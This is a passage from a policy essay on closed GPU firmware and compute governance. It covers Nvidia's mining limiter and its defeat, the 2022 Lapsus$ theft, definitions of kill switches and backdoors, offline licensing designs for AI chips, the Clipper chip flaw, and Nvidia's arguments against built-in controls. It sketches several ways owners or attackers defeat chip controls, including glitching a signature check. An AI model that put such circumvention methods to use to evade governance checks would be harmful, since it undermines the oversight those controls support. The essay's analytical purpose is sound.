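Some refusals have also turned out to be temporary. Bridgman wrote that AMD eventually opened its video encoding and decoding code, though colleagues had said at the start that it never could. In 2017 AMD refused requests for its security processor's source code, including one from Edward Snowden. Slashdot's *AMD Has No Plans To Release PSP Code* quotes AMD executives as having "no plans on releasing it to the public". Six years later AMD published its SEV firmware, which runs on that processor.

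### Product tiers and paid features

Chipmakers often sell one chip design as several products. They may switch off part of the circuitry or limit a function in software, and charge more for the version without the limit. An owner who could load any firmware might turn the cheap product into the expensive one, or pretend to have done so. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* attributes Nvidia's decision to enforce signatures on its cards' firmware to fraud around 2010, when many sellers cheated buyers with graphics cards that carried the wrong firmware. Nvidia's 2014 notice to the Nouveau developers, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, gave no reason for the change but expected it to be unpopular. The signatures also stopped hobbyists from modifying their own cards.

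Vendors also charge for functions after the sale. Nvidia sells licences for its virtual GPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine fetches a licence from a server, and if it can't get one, it runs normally at first and then loses performance. This is similar to the offline licensing that some researchers propose for AI governance, except that renewal depends on whether the customer has paid.

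Intel tried something similar in its server processors. Intel On Demand, introduced with a generation of Xeon chips in 2023, let customers pay to activate accelerators already built into the processor. The scheme's Linux driver is open source, so anyone can read how it passes a certificate to the processor. The processor then checks whether Intel issued the certificate, and only Intel can create a valid one.

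Intel's scheme suggests that paid features depend much more on control of the signing keys than on secret code. If a vendor published the source of its licence check, customers could see which functions they had bought but could not use, and some might resent it, but they still could not switch those functions on. A vendor has a stronger commercial reason to object to a regulator holding its own signing key, because the vendor would no longer decide alone what its chips do after sale, and its customers would know that. No vendor seems to have given this as its reason for keeping firmware closed, but it follows from how vendors earn money from these features.

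#### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has also restricted what owners may compute. In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers could not find any. That February Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. It later extended the limiter to other cards under the name Lite Hash Rate. ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists* (2022) describes the aim as getting more cards to gamers. Nvidia announced a line of cards for miners at the same time, so it also had a commercial interest in separating the two groups.

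Nvidia said that nobody could remove the limiter because the driver, the card's firmware and the chip checked one another. Within weeks, however, the company accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on some systems. Developers of mining software then recovered the lost speed in stages, and by May 2022 some were advertising full performance.

Keeping both the driver and the firmware closed did not protect the limiter. A governance mechanism that had to detect a forbidden type of training run would face a similar problem, because owners could keep changing how their calculations looked until the chip no longer detected them. A licence check is easier because it only has to verify a signature. But any mechanism would be exposed to the kind of mistake Nvidia made with its test driver, and outsiders would be more likely to notice such a mistake before the release reached many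 chips if the mechanism's code were public.

### Support costs, liability and security

Opening code takes work, and for a long time Nvidia saw little benefit in it. Slashdot's *NVIDIA's Andy Ritger On Linux Drivers* reports a 2007 interview in which Ritger, who led Nvidia's Unix driver team, said that the closed Linux driver shares code with the company's drivers for other systems. Nvidia therefore could not open the Linux driver without exposing much of the others. In a later interview, summarised in Slashdot's *NVIDIA Driver Developer Discusses Linux Graphics*, Ritger said that an open-source strategy like AMD's would take a lot of time and was unlikely. At the time, Nvidia's website recorded one download of the Linux graphics driver for every 200 of the Windows one.

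That calculation has changed. Data centres brought in $194 billion of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, according to NVIDIA, and most data-centre servers run Linux. Vendors can also limit the burden of publishing code. They can refuse outsiders' changes, as AMD does for its SEV firmware, and need not promise that the next version will be compatible. They may still attract criticism. Asay thinks companies fear opening their code badly, because open-source developers often attack those that choose the wrong licence or keep too much control. Nvidia faced some of that criticism in 2022. A small, separate piece of governance code would take little work to publish by comparison, though the vendor would have to keep its build reproducible for as long as regulators relied on it.

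Liability is harder to assess, because vendors do not appear to have cited it as a reason for keeping firmware closed. Signing already prevents an owner from loading modified firmware that damages the chip and then demanding a replacement, but a customer suing over a defect might use published source code to show that the vendor knew about it. Governance code would bring a larger risk. If a licence check failed by mistake and slowed thousands of GPUs during a training run, the customer could lose a great deal of money and sue. The vendor would face that risk whether or not the code was public, so it is a reason to resist governance code itself.

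Secrecy may also slow attackers down, since they can find exploitable bugs faster with the source code. The standard reply is the principle, set out by the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Skilled attackers can study the binary without the source, but most people who would report a bug can't or won't. Intel publishes the source code of its audio firmware, though its chips still check the firmware's signature. The reply is weakest for code in read-only memory, because the vendor can't fix a bug there if an attacker finds it first. But the most likely attacker on a governance mechanism is the chip's owner, who may have years to work on it in private, so a design that relied on the owner never learning how it worked would be a poor one.

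### The 2022 theft of Nvidia's data

In 2022 hackers stole some of the material Nvidia tries to protect. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022) recounts that in late February a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data from the company's network, including schematics, source code for drivers and firmware, and employees' credentials. Nvidia confirmed that the thieves had taken intellectual property, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online*, but the total size and most of the listed contents are the group's claims.

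The group released much less. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets* puts the first batch at 20 GB. PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reports that the group leaked the source code of DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening game images with AI, and details of six supposed unannounced GPUs. The group also leaked credentials for more than 71,000 accounts. Nvidia had fewer than 25,000 employees at the time, so many of the accounts must have belonged to former staff or other people.

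The thieves first demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter from its 30-series cards. In return they offered to "forget about" a large folder of hardware files. They also claimed to have their own tool that bypassed the limiter completely. On March 1 they also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers for Windows, macOS and Linux open source forever. In a message that PortSwigger reproduced, they threatened to publish the complete chip files for its recent GPUs if it refused. The file types they listed included Verilog, a language in which engineers write RTL. The deadline was Friday, March 4, according to ThreatDown. Nvidia did not give in to either demand, and the group does not appear to have published the complete chip files.

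Nvidia released its open kernel modules about ten weeks later, probably by coincidence rather than as a concession. That May, Christian Schaller of Red Hat, whom Asay quotes, wrote that his company had been working with Nvidia towards an open kernel driver for "a couple of years". Nvidia also kept its firmware and libraries closed, so it gave up much less than the thieves had demanded.

Most of the documented harm had little to do with rivals reading source code. Employees had to change their passwords, and security researchers soon found malware signed with two expired Nvidia certificates from the leak. The signatures could help the malware pass as genuine Nvidia software on Windows. Criminals could use the certificates because the private keys leaked with them, and a vendor that publishes source code does not publish its keys.

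Nvidia said at the time that it expected no disruption to its business. Its yearly revenue has since grown about eightfold, and no one appears to have traced a competitor's product to the stolen files. This is weak evidence that exposure is harmless, because the AI boom would have hidden even a large loss. AMD or Intel would also have risked a ruinous lawsuit by using the files, and a company beyond the reach of US courts could have used them secretly.

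*Nvidia Hacked* (2022), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, judged the material stolen from Nvidia important to national security. A reader suggested in the comments that open drivers would make the stolen chip files far more useful to Chinese companies trying to catch up, because the drivers would help explain the files. If that is right, the harm from publishing firmware depends partly on what rivals have already obtained, and Nvidia can't be sure who has copies of the rest of the stolen files.

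## What counts as a kill switch or a backdoor

Commercial reasons may explain why vendors keep firmware closed, but Nvidia's public arguments against governance mechanisms are about kill switches and backdoors. People often treat the two as the same. *Kill switches*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, describes kill switches as "like backdoors in electrical equipment".

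The confusion dates back to at least 2008. In September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and Syrian radar gave no warning. Bloggers speculated that someone had shut down the radar's processors by sending a code to a hidden "backdoor" in them. Sally Adee retold the story in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Farber (2008) circulated its opening on a mailing list. The function, if it existed, was a backdoor because it was secret and a kill switch because it disabled the chip. Most proposed governance mechanisms would not be both.

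### Two definitions

A kill switch lets someone other than the operator disable a chip. Disabling includes slowing the chip to 1% of its normal speed, or withholding permission that the chip regularly needs from someone else to keep running. The operator is whoever is entitled to run the chip, so a thief is not the operator.

NIST's glossary defines a backdoor as an "undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* adds that it must be built in deliberately, which excludes ordinary bugs, and divides it into four parts. In a router with a secret maintenance password, the login page is the input source, the check for that password is the trigger, the code that skips the normal login is the payload, and administrator access is the privileged state.

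Zdziarski (2016) set a stricter test in *Backdoor*, under which a mechanism is a backdoor only if it subverts the purposes the maker disclosed to the owner, runs without the owner's consent and is controlled by an undisclosed party.

Some people use "backdoor" more broadly. The GNU Project, which campaigns for software that users are free to change, includes the iPhone's remote wipe and Windows 10's forced updates in its list *Proprietary Back Doors*, even though Microsoft does not hide the updates. If the word covers publicly known functions, publishing a governance mechanism's code could never refute the charge that it is a backdoor.

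### Five properties

Arguments about built-in controls conflate five properties: whether the vendor discloses the function, whether the operator consents to it, who holds the key, whether the function can disable the chip or only report on it, and whether anyone can patch or remove the function. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* combines most of them when it objects to controls that use a permanent flaw to disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge or consent.

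A vendor can disclose a function to different degrees, by announcing that it exists, naming the people who control it, or publishing the code. Zdziarski looks only at what the maker tells the owner. The Clipper chip was a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, and he classed a telephone containing it as backdoored even though the press had covered the chip.

An operator can also know about a function without agreeing to it. A company that turns on location reporting to satisfy its insurer has consented. But if the law requires the function in every accelerator, a buyer has little choice, and Zdziarski does not count consent that the owner was forced to give or cannot withdraw.

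Only the keyholder can use the function. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes signed computing budgets for AI agents, treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority, whether that is a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must act together.

A chip that only reports its location keeps running wherever it is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that also deactivate themselves or lose some functions if they move to an unauthorised area.

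Being able to patch a function is also different from being able to remove it. A vendor can usually fix a fault in firmware, but signature checks prevent the operator from removing the function. If the function is built into the chip's circuits, neither can change it after manufacture.

Whether a function is a kill switch depends on who holds the key and what the function can do, and whether it is a backdoor depends mainly on disclosure. Consent and permanence affect whether people should accept a function, but a permanent lock that everyone objects to is still not a backdoor if its maker has fully disclosed it.

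### Hard cases

The table assumes a typical version of each function.

| Case | Disclosed? | Does the operator consent? | Who holds the key? | Disable or report? | Who can patch or remove it? | Kill switch? | Backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone owner's remote wipe | Yes | Yes | Owner | Disable | Vendor patches, owner turns it off | No | No |
| Location check that only reports | Yes | Depends on the law | Chip signs, verifier checks | Report | Vendor patches | No | No |
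| Covert location reporter | No | No | Hidden party | Report | Vendor, if it knows | No | Yes |
| Licence that expires unless renewed offline | Yes | Depends on the law | Regulator | Disable | Vendor patches if it is in firmware | Yes | No |
| Boot lock required by law and fully published | Yes | No | Regulator | Disable | Nobody, if it is in the circuits | Yes | No |
| Vendor's power to sign or withhold updates | Usually | In part | Vendor | Neither, until an update does | Owner can refuse updates | Not by itself | No, unless used secretly |
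| Paid feature unlocked by the vendor | Yes | Yes, by purchase | Vendor | Disable one feature | Vendor | Not unless the chip is useless without it | No |

Qualcomm (2015) marketed SafeSwitch, a security function in its phone chips, as a "kill switch solution", but the phone's owner controls it and can switch a recovered phone back on. It would be a kill switch in the narrower sense if the phone company could disable the phone without the owner asking.

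A regulator who could stop smuggled GPUs through a lock built into every GPU could also stop lawful buyers' GPUs, so the lock is a kill switch whatever one thinks of the smugglers. A government may see the buyer of a smuggled GPU much as the owner of a stolen phone sees the thief, but the phone's owner can disable only their own phone.

#### A published lock and a secret reporter

Many devices already have a mild form of boot lock. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the Secure Enclave in iPhones and MacBooks, which allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. Such a lock need not give anyone a way to stop a device that already has legitimate software.

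The lock in the table is stricter, because the chip starts only if it has a current approval signed by a government agency. Suppose the vendor publishes the lock's code and circuits and names the agency. The lock is still a kill switch, because the agency can stop the chip from starting by withholding approval. It is not a backdoor, because the operator knows what it does and who controls it, and it gives nobody a hidden way past the chip's protections. On Zdziarski's test, the operator has not consented, but the lock does what its maker disclosed and a disclosed party controls it.

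It may still be harmful. Zdziarski thought a law forcing companies to install disclosed government surveillance tools would create something "much worse than a backdoor". A boot lock need not spy on anyone, but its operator could not refuse it either.

Suppose a GPU's firmware contains an undocumented command that reports the GPU's location to anyone who sends a certain network packet. In Thomas and Francillon's terms, the network connection is the input source, the packet is the trigger, the code that sends the location is the payload, and the sender gets information they should not have access to. The command is a backdoor but not a kill switch, because it can't stop the GPU.

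The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a bill on chip tracking, argues that a disclosed location check is neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes the same point about checks that time a signal. Both are right about the design, but a particular chip could have hidden commands, and outsiders can't rule that out while its firmware is closed. Publishing the firmware with a reproducible build would therefore partly address fears of a backdoor. It would not address an operator's objection to a kill switch, which works just as well when its code is public.

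### Offline licensing

Offline licensing is the most developed proposal for a disclosed kill switch. It came from two January 2024 reports, one by CNAS and the other by the research organisation RAND. In the CNAS version, which Knight (2024) described in Wired, a government or international regulator could cut off access to AI training by refusing to renew a licence.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the idea into a design that needs only new firmware. A licence is a small signed file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip uses it as follows:

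1. After checking its own firmware, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the number is higher than any it has used before and that the allowance is reasonable. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so the vendor's signature protects it from tampering.
3. The chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
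4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

None of this requires the chip to have an internet connection, because the operator could request licences by email and copy them across. The regulator doesn't send a command to turn the chip off, because there is no reliable way to get one to a shielded, unconnected chip in an unknown place, as Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. An operator could stop chips by unplugging them, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers under emergency shutdown, but a regulator can't count on a smuggler to do that.

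The control is also slow, because an operator who has saved up licences can keep operating after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator require proof that an operator has used its old licences before issuing more.

Petrie thought the H100 already had the main features needed, because Nvidia's product brief lists signature checks and protection against reinstalling older firmware. It was unclear how much secure memory was free to record used licences. If there were room for only tens of them, each licence would have to last longer, and the regulator could not act as quickly. Petrie estimated that a vendor could build a proof of concept in three months and deploy the system within a year. Ansari's rating two years later was much less optimistic.

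#### What followed

Firmware gives an attacker a single check to defeat. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how an attacker could replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small security blocks through the chip's circuits. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and needs its own licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would total 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

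The added security makes mistakes harder to fix, because the regulator's public key would be part of the circuits and a firmware update could not replace it. Someone who stole the matching private key could issue unlimited licences, which would free chips from control. If an attacker destroyed every copy of it, all the chips that depended on it would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

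Sharing the key among several parties guards against theft, but it can make disabling chips easier. Ansari suggests that requiring approval from all or a majority of a group of governments could reduce any one party's power over the switch. A majority rule could do this, but if every government has to sign each licence, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing.

### Does a signing key already give the vendor this power?

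Petrie's firmware design needs only an update signed by the chip's vendor, not new hardware. Nvidia alone already decides which management firmware its GPUs will run, so it may seem to have the equivalent of a kill switch.

The best argument for saying so is that Nvidia would have to add very little. It could write a licence check, sign it and include it in an ordinary driver release, since the management firmware comes with the driver. Operators could not read the firmware's source to find the check, or build a version without it. They could stay on the old release, but then they would miss security fixes, and once they had updated, rollback protection could keep them from going back. Companies have used updates against their customers before. The GNU Project lists a 2023 HP update that made printers refuse other companies' ink cartridges. A government could also order a vendor to ship such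 an update, and Zdziarski points out that an update system under secret government control becomes a backdoor.

The best argument against counting a signing key as a kill switch is that a key alone does nothing to a chip. The vendor has to get new firmware onto the chip, and the operator of a data centre can refuse the update or disconnect the machines. Firmware that the chip already accepts normally keeps working. To reach chips already sold, Petrie's own plan relies on a law compelling the update, or on making warranties and future purchases depend on it, and a vendor with a working kill switch would need neither. If the power to sign a harmful update counted as a kill switch, almost every modern phone and computer would also have one.

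The case against calling firmware signing a kill switch is stronger for today's GPUs. If the operator does nothing, a GPU with ordinary firmware signing keeps working, while one with an offline licence stops. Still, the signing key gives the vendor most of what it needs to make a kill switch for customers who keep updating. The vendor therefore has more power over law-abiding companies that install every security fix than over the smugglers export controls are meant to stop, who can keep old firmware on disconnected machines.

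Open firmware would make this power harder to abuse in secret, because operators could check an update for a new restriction before installing it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a more direct limit on the vendor. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it.

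## Nvidia's argument against built-in controls

Nvidia published its fullest case against built-in controls in August 2025. At the time, some members of the US Congress were pressing for its chips to report their location, and a Chinese regulator suspected that they already could.

### The H20 summons

In May 2025 US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips so that officials could catch smuggling to China. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks. Neither measure required a kill switch in the chips.

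Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker Hopper-generation accelerator, to sell in China under US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April and allowed it again in mid-July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that serious security problems had come to light, that US lawmakers had called for tracking features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature".

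The regulator named neither the experts nor a particular flaw. English versions of its last claim also differ. TRT World (2025) carried a version in which Nvidia's chips have these technologies, but the Geopolitechs translation could mean only that the technologies are ready to use. The regulator published no technical evidence, and none seems to have appeared since. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, CTV News reported. Outsiders could not check this either, because the H20's management firmware is closed.

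A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger was a formal cybersecurity review. Micron, a US maker of memory chips, failed one in 2023, less than two months after the review began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains.

Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. President Trump then agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, but the company had sold none by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the first deliveries came in August, under import licences that China granted case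 by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts licensed sales of Hopper products at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without saying why. By then, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for China's approval.

AsiaOne attributes China's restrictions to the country's wish to depend less on US technology. Fear of backdoors may have contributed to the poor sales, but it may also have been a pretext, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much it mattered.

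### Six premises

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which NVIDIA published five days after the summons. Reber does not mention China, the H20 or any bill. He assures customers that Nvidia's GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors, and he argues to policymakers that they never should. His argument rests on six premises:

1. A built-in control is a single point of failure.
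2. Attackers will find it and use it.
3. Nobody can patch a flaw that is wired into the chip.
4. The control acts without the user's knowledge and consent.
5. It destroys trust in US technology.
6. Optional software, which the user controls, is the right alternative.

The claims about attackers and patching explain why a single point of failure would be so dangerous, but the claims about consent and trust would matter even if the control were perfectly secure. Reber doesn't argue that such controls would be too hard to build. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia staff privately told him tracking was feasible.

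### The Clipper chip

Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement that let the government decrypt calls, and AT&T agreed to use that instead. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

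The government announced Clipper in April 1993. It used key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of a key in case the government needs it:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key, the unit key. Two escrow agencies each held a share of the unit key, and neither share was any use alone.
2. For each call, the two phones agreed on a new session key to encrypt the conversation.
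3. The chip then sent a 128-bit access field. It contained the serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). A further key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole field.
4. Police with a wiretap could open the field, read the serial number and ask both agencies for their shares. By combining the shares they got the unit key, which gave them the session key and so the conversation.

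The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid access field, a rule meant to stop users from leaving the field out. But the chip did not have the sending chip's unit key, so it could test only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a user could find by trial and error a field that the receiving chip would accept but that would be useless to the police. Blaze described this flaw in April 1994, and the New York Times soon reported it on its front page.

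That June, NIST pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw affected only police access and did not expose anyone's calls, as Blaze's draft had also said. NIST also quoted his estimate that the trick took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call.

The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users escape the government's control while keeping the strong encryption. It did not let outsiders tamper with anyone's calls, although Reber writes that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners will defeat a control than that hackers will use it against them. A GPU smuggler is in much the same position as a Clipper user exploiting that flaw, which is a serious problem for governance mechanisms but a different one from the problem Reber describes.

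Clipper is a better comparison on secrecy. The government classified its encryption algorithm and the details of the access field. Blaze had two Clipper phones, but testing the chip would have meant removing it from a phone and reverse-engineering its connections. His work became much easier when the NSA gave him a sample device and let him publish what he found. Outsiders would face similar obstacles if a vendor kept its governance firmware closed.

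The argument is weaker for keys. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw, partly because its growing database of users' keys would have attracted thieves, who could have used them to listen to calls. The agencies also had to be ready to release keys whenever police had a wiretap. A regulator that ran offline licensing would need only a few signing keys. It could keep them disconnected from any network and sign licences in batches, and a thief could not use them to read anyone's data.

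Blaze's other reason was cost, since Clipper needed special hardware while software could encrypt calls almost for free. NIST stressed that Clipper was voluntary, so buyers could choose something else. If US law required a control in every advanced American accelerator, buyers who objected would have to buy foreign chips.

### Single points of failure

Reber notes that Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. If they all had the same remote off-switch, one stolen key or mistaken command could stop them all at once. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Even Petrie, who designed the embedded off-switch, accepts that flaws in its security blocks could stop legitimate use, although he thinks chipmakers could manage the risk as they do for other circuits.

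Reber's list overstates the danger, because most proposals cover only data-centre accelerators. The harm also depends on the design, since someone who stole the key to a remote off-switch could shut chips down, but could only keep them running with the key to an offline licensing scheme. Under such a scheme, every chip would still eventually stop if the regulator issued no more licences. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) rejects complete shutdown as too drastic, partly because it would interrupt other work on the same system, and favours continuous control that slows a chip only when necessary. A fault in such a control could still do damage, but would not necessarily stop everything.

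Nvidia's firmware-signing key is already a single point of failure, since anyone who stole it could sign an update that disabled every GPU that installed it. Nvidia could fairly reply that customers need signed firmware for their own protection, whereas a regulator's key would add a risk without benefiting them. But the argument then depends on whether the benefit to the public is worth the extra risk, so it doesn't establish the claim in Reber's heading that such controls are "always a bad idea".

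### What attackers could do

Nvidia knows from experience that attackers are persistent. Developers of mining software defeated its cryptocurrency mining limiter in a little over a year, and the hackers who broke into its network in 2022 leaked two of its signing certificates and their private keys.

But as Kerckhoffs's principle implies, an attacker who found a control would still need the private key or a bug to use it, even if its design were public. Nvidia relies on the same principle when it says openly that its GPUs accept only signed code.

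Nvidia would probably answer that bugs are common and that every new function adds code that may contain them. A hostile intelligence service could buy a few GPUs and study them for years, looking for bugs. This is a strong argument against any control that accepts commands over a network. It is weaker against an offline licence, which the operator copies onto the machine by hand, because a remote attacker would first have to break into the data centre. But owners who want to escape the licence already have access to the machines.

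### Patching

Reber calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", which is accurate for a control in the chip's circuits. But a hardware flaw is not always beyond repair. Reber also praises the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018. Those flaws were in the circuits too, and companies reduced the danger with software and microcode updates, which slowed processors somewhat.

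Several proposals avoid the problem by putting the control in firmware. Petrie's 2024 licensing design needs only a firmware update. Petrie and colleagues also propose a guarantee processor whose firmware the parties could configure with different rules.

Nvidia could answer that software can often work around an ordinary hardware flaw, but the designers of a kill switch would try to make that impossible. A control in firmware raises a different worry, because whoever signs the updates could tighten the restrictions later. Firmware is also easier for owners to attack, which is why Petrie's 2025 design moved the control into the circuits. Reber's objection therefore applies most strongly to the designs that smugglers would find hardest to defeat.

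### Knowledge and consent

Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some US car lenders fit a similar device, which stops the car from starting if the borrower falls behind on payments. They disclose it in the loan contract, so even borrowers who hate the device know it is there.

Operators would also know about a control that Congress required by law. Reber objects to controls that act without the user's knowledge, which few proponents of chip governance want. His objection applies better to closed firmware, since operators cannot read the code to see whether it contains more than the law requires.

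His argument about consent is stronger. Nvidia could say that a customer who needs accelerators and can't buy them without the control has not really agreed to it. The usual answer is that governments impose many safety rules on products without asking each buyer. That may justify a control without making it voluntary.

### Foreign trust

The H20 summons is the best evidence for this premise. Chinese officials cited American tracking proposals as a reason to suspect a chip already on sale, although Congress had passed none of them. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political rather than technical, because many states would refuse to give anyone so much leverage over them. A country that relied on such chips for its hospitals or its army would have good reason to worry, however secure the disabling mechanism was.

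China's conduct is a poor test of the premise, though. Micron failed its review even though the tracking proposals concern AI accelerators, not memory chips. Ten days before the H20 summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, while their government held up most of the rest. If China means to replace American chips anyway, Nvidia will not keep the Chinese market for long by leaving out a control.

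Nvidia might reply that China is only one market and that a real control would give every other government the same excuse. Its customers in Europe, the Gulf and Asia might then look for other suppliers. This is plausible, but Reber offers no evidence about those buyers. Some might prefer an accelerator with a location check if it made a US export licence easier to get.

### Optional software

Reber rightly rejects the comparison between a GPU kill switch and a phone's remote wipe, because the phone's owner controls the wipe and can turn it off. He prefers software for diagnostics, monitoring, bug reporting and patching that customers use knowingly and willingly.

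Such software helps honest customers, but a smuggler can leave it off. A government that wants to find or stop diverted chips needs something that works without the owner's cooperation, and Reber doesn't say how optional software could provide it. Nvidia could argue that honest customers' reports still help, because investigators can then concentrate on the GPUs that don't report. Nvidia has since gone beyond optional software. In November 2026 it said it would require non-US companies that rent out GPUs to use its location-checking tool. A few days later its chief executive told a Senate committee in written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

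### If the mechanism were disclosed and its code open

If a vendor announced a governance mechanism, named the people who held its keys, and published its code with a reproducible build, some of Reber's premises would no longer hold, but others would hardly change.

| Premise | Effect of disclosure and open code |
|---|---|
| Single point of failure | Survives, because reviewers may find bugs but someone still holds the key |
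| Attackers will find it | Fails as a claim about hidden functions, but bugs and stolen keys remain a danger |
| Nobody can patch it | Survives for circuits and does not apply to firmware |
| No knowledge or consent | Fails for knowledge and survives for consent |
| Lost foreign trust | Weakens for fears of spying but survives for fears of being cut off |
| Optional software is enough | Unaffected, because smugglers can still refuse to run it |

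More of Nvidia's argument fails if the mechanism can only report. If a published location check broke or someone stole its key, the regulator might get false reports, but the GPU would keep working. Buyers could still object that they never agreed to the check and that it told a foreign government where their chips were.

Reber never discusses published governance firmware. He writes that there is no such thing as a good "secret" backdoor, but doesn't say what he would think of a control that was not secret. He also supports "independent validation" and says that Nvidia has always supported "open, transparent software", although he seems to mean tools for customers rather than the code that controls the chip. These principles don't rule out a published mechanism, and the call for independent validation is an argument for one.

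The same principles would help Nvidia defend itself. The Chinese regulator asked the company for materials to support its explanation. With the firmware's source code and a reproducible build, the regulator's engineers could have searched for a remote shutdown command and confirmed that the H20 ran the code they had read, though they would still have had to trust the circuits. Petrie says of his own off-switch that outsiders' trust would depend on a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and the way keys get into the chips.

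### The commercial motive

Nvidia had a lot of money at stake because it had just regained permission to sell the H20 in China, and a chip that Washington could track or disable would be harder to sell there. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits by endangering national security, as Hendrix (2026) records in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. In his written testimony, Huang presents Nvidia's commercial interests as aligned with the national interest, arguing that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

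An interest in foreign sales doesn't determine whether Reber's security argument is right. NIST had an interest in defending Clipper in 1994, but it was right that Blaze's flaw exposed nobody's calls. Blaze, who worked for the company that sold Clipper phones, was right about the flaw. Anyone can judge whether a shared key creates a single point of failure without considering who benefits.

Outsiders can't check Reber's claim that Nvidia's chips contain no backdoors, so motive matters more here. Nvidia would lose sales if it admitted to a backdoor. It would probably lose far more if someone found one after this flat denial, so it has a strong reason not to install one. But a government could order a company to install a backdoor and keep quiet about it, and customers who can't inspect the firmware have no good way to rule that out.

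## Chip-tracking law, industry lobbying and Nvidia's opt-in monitoring software

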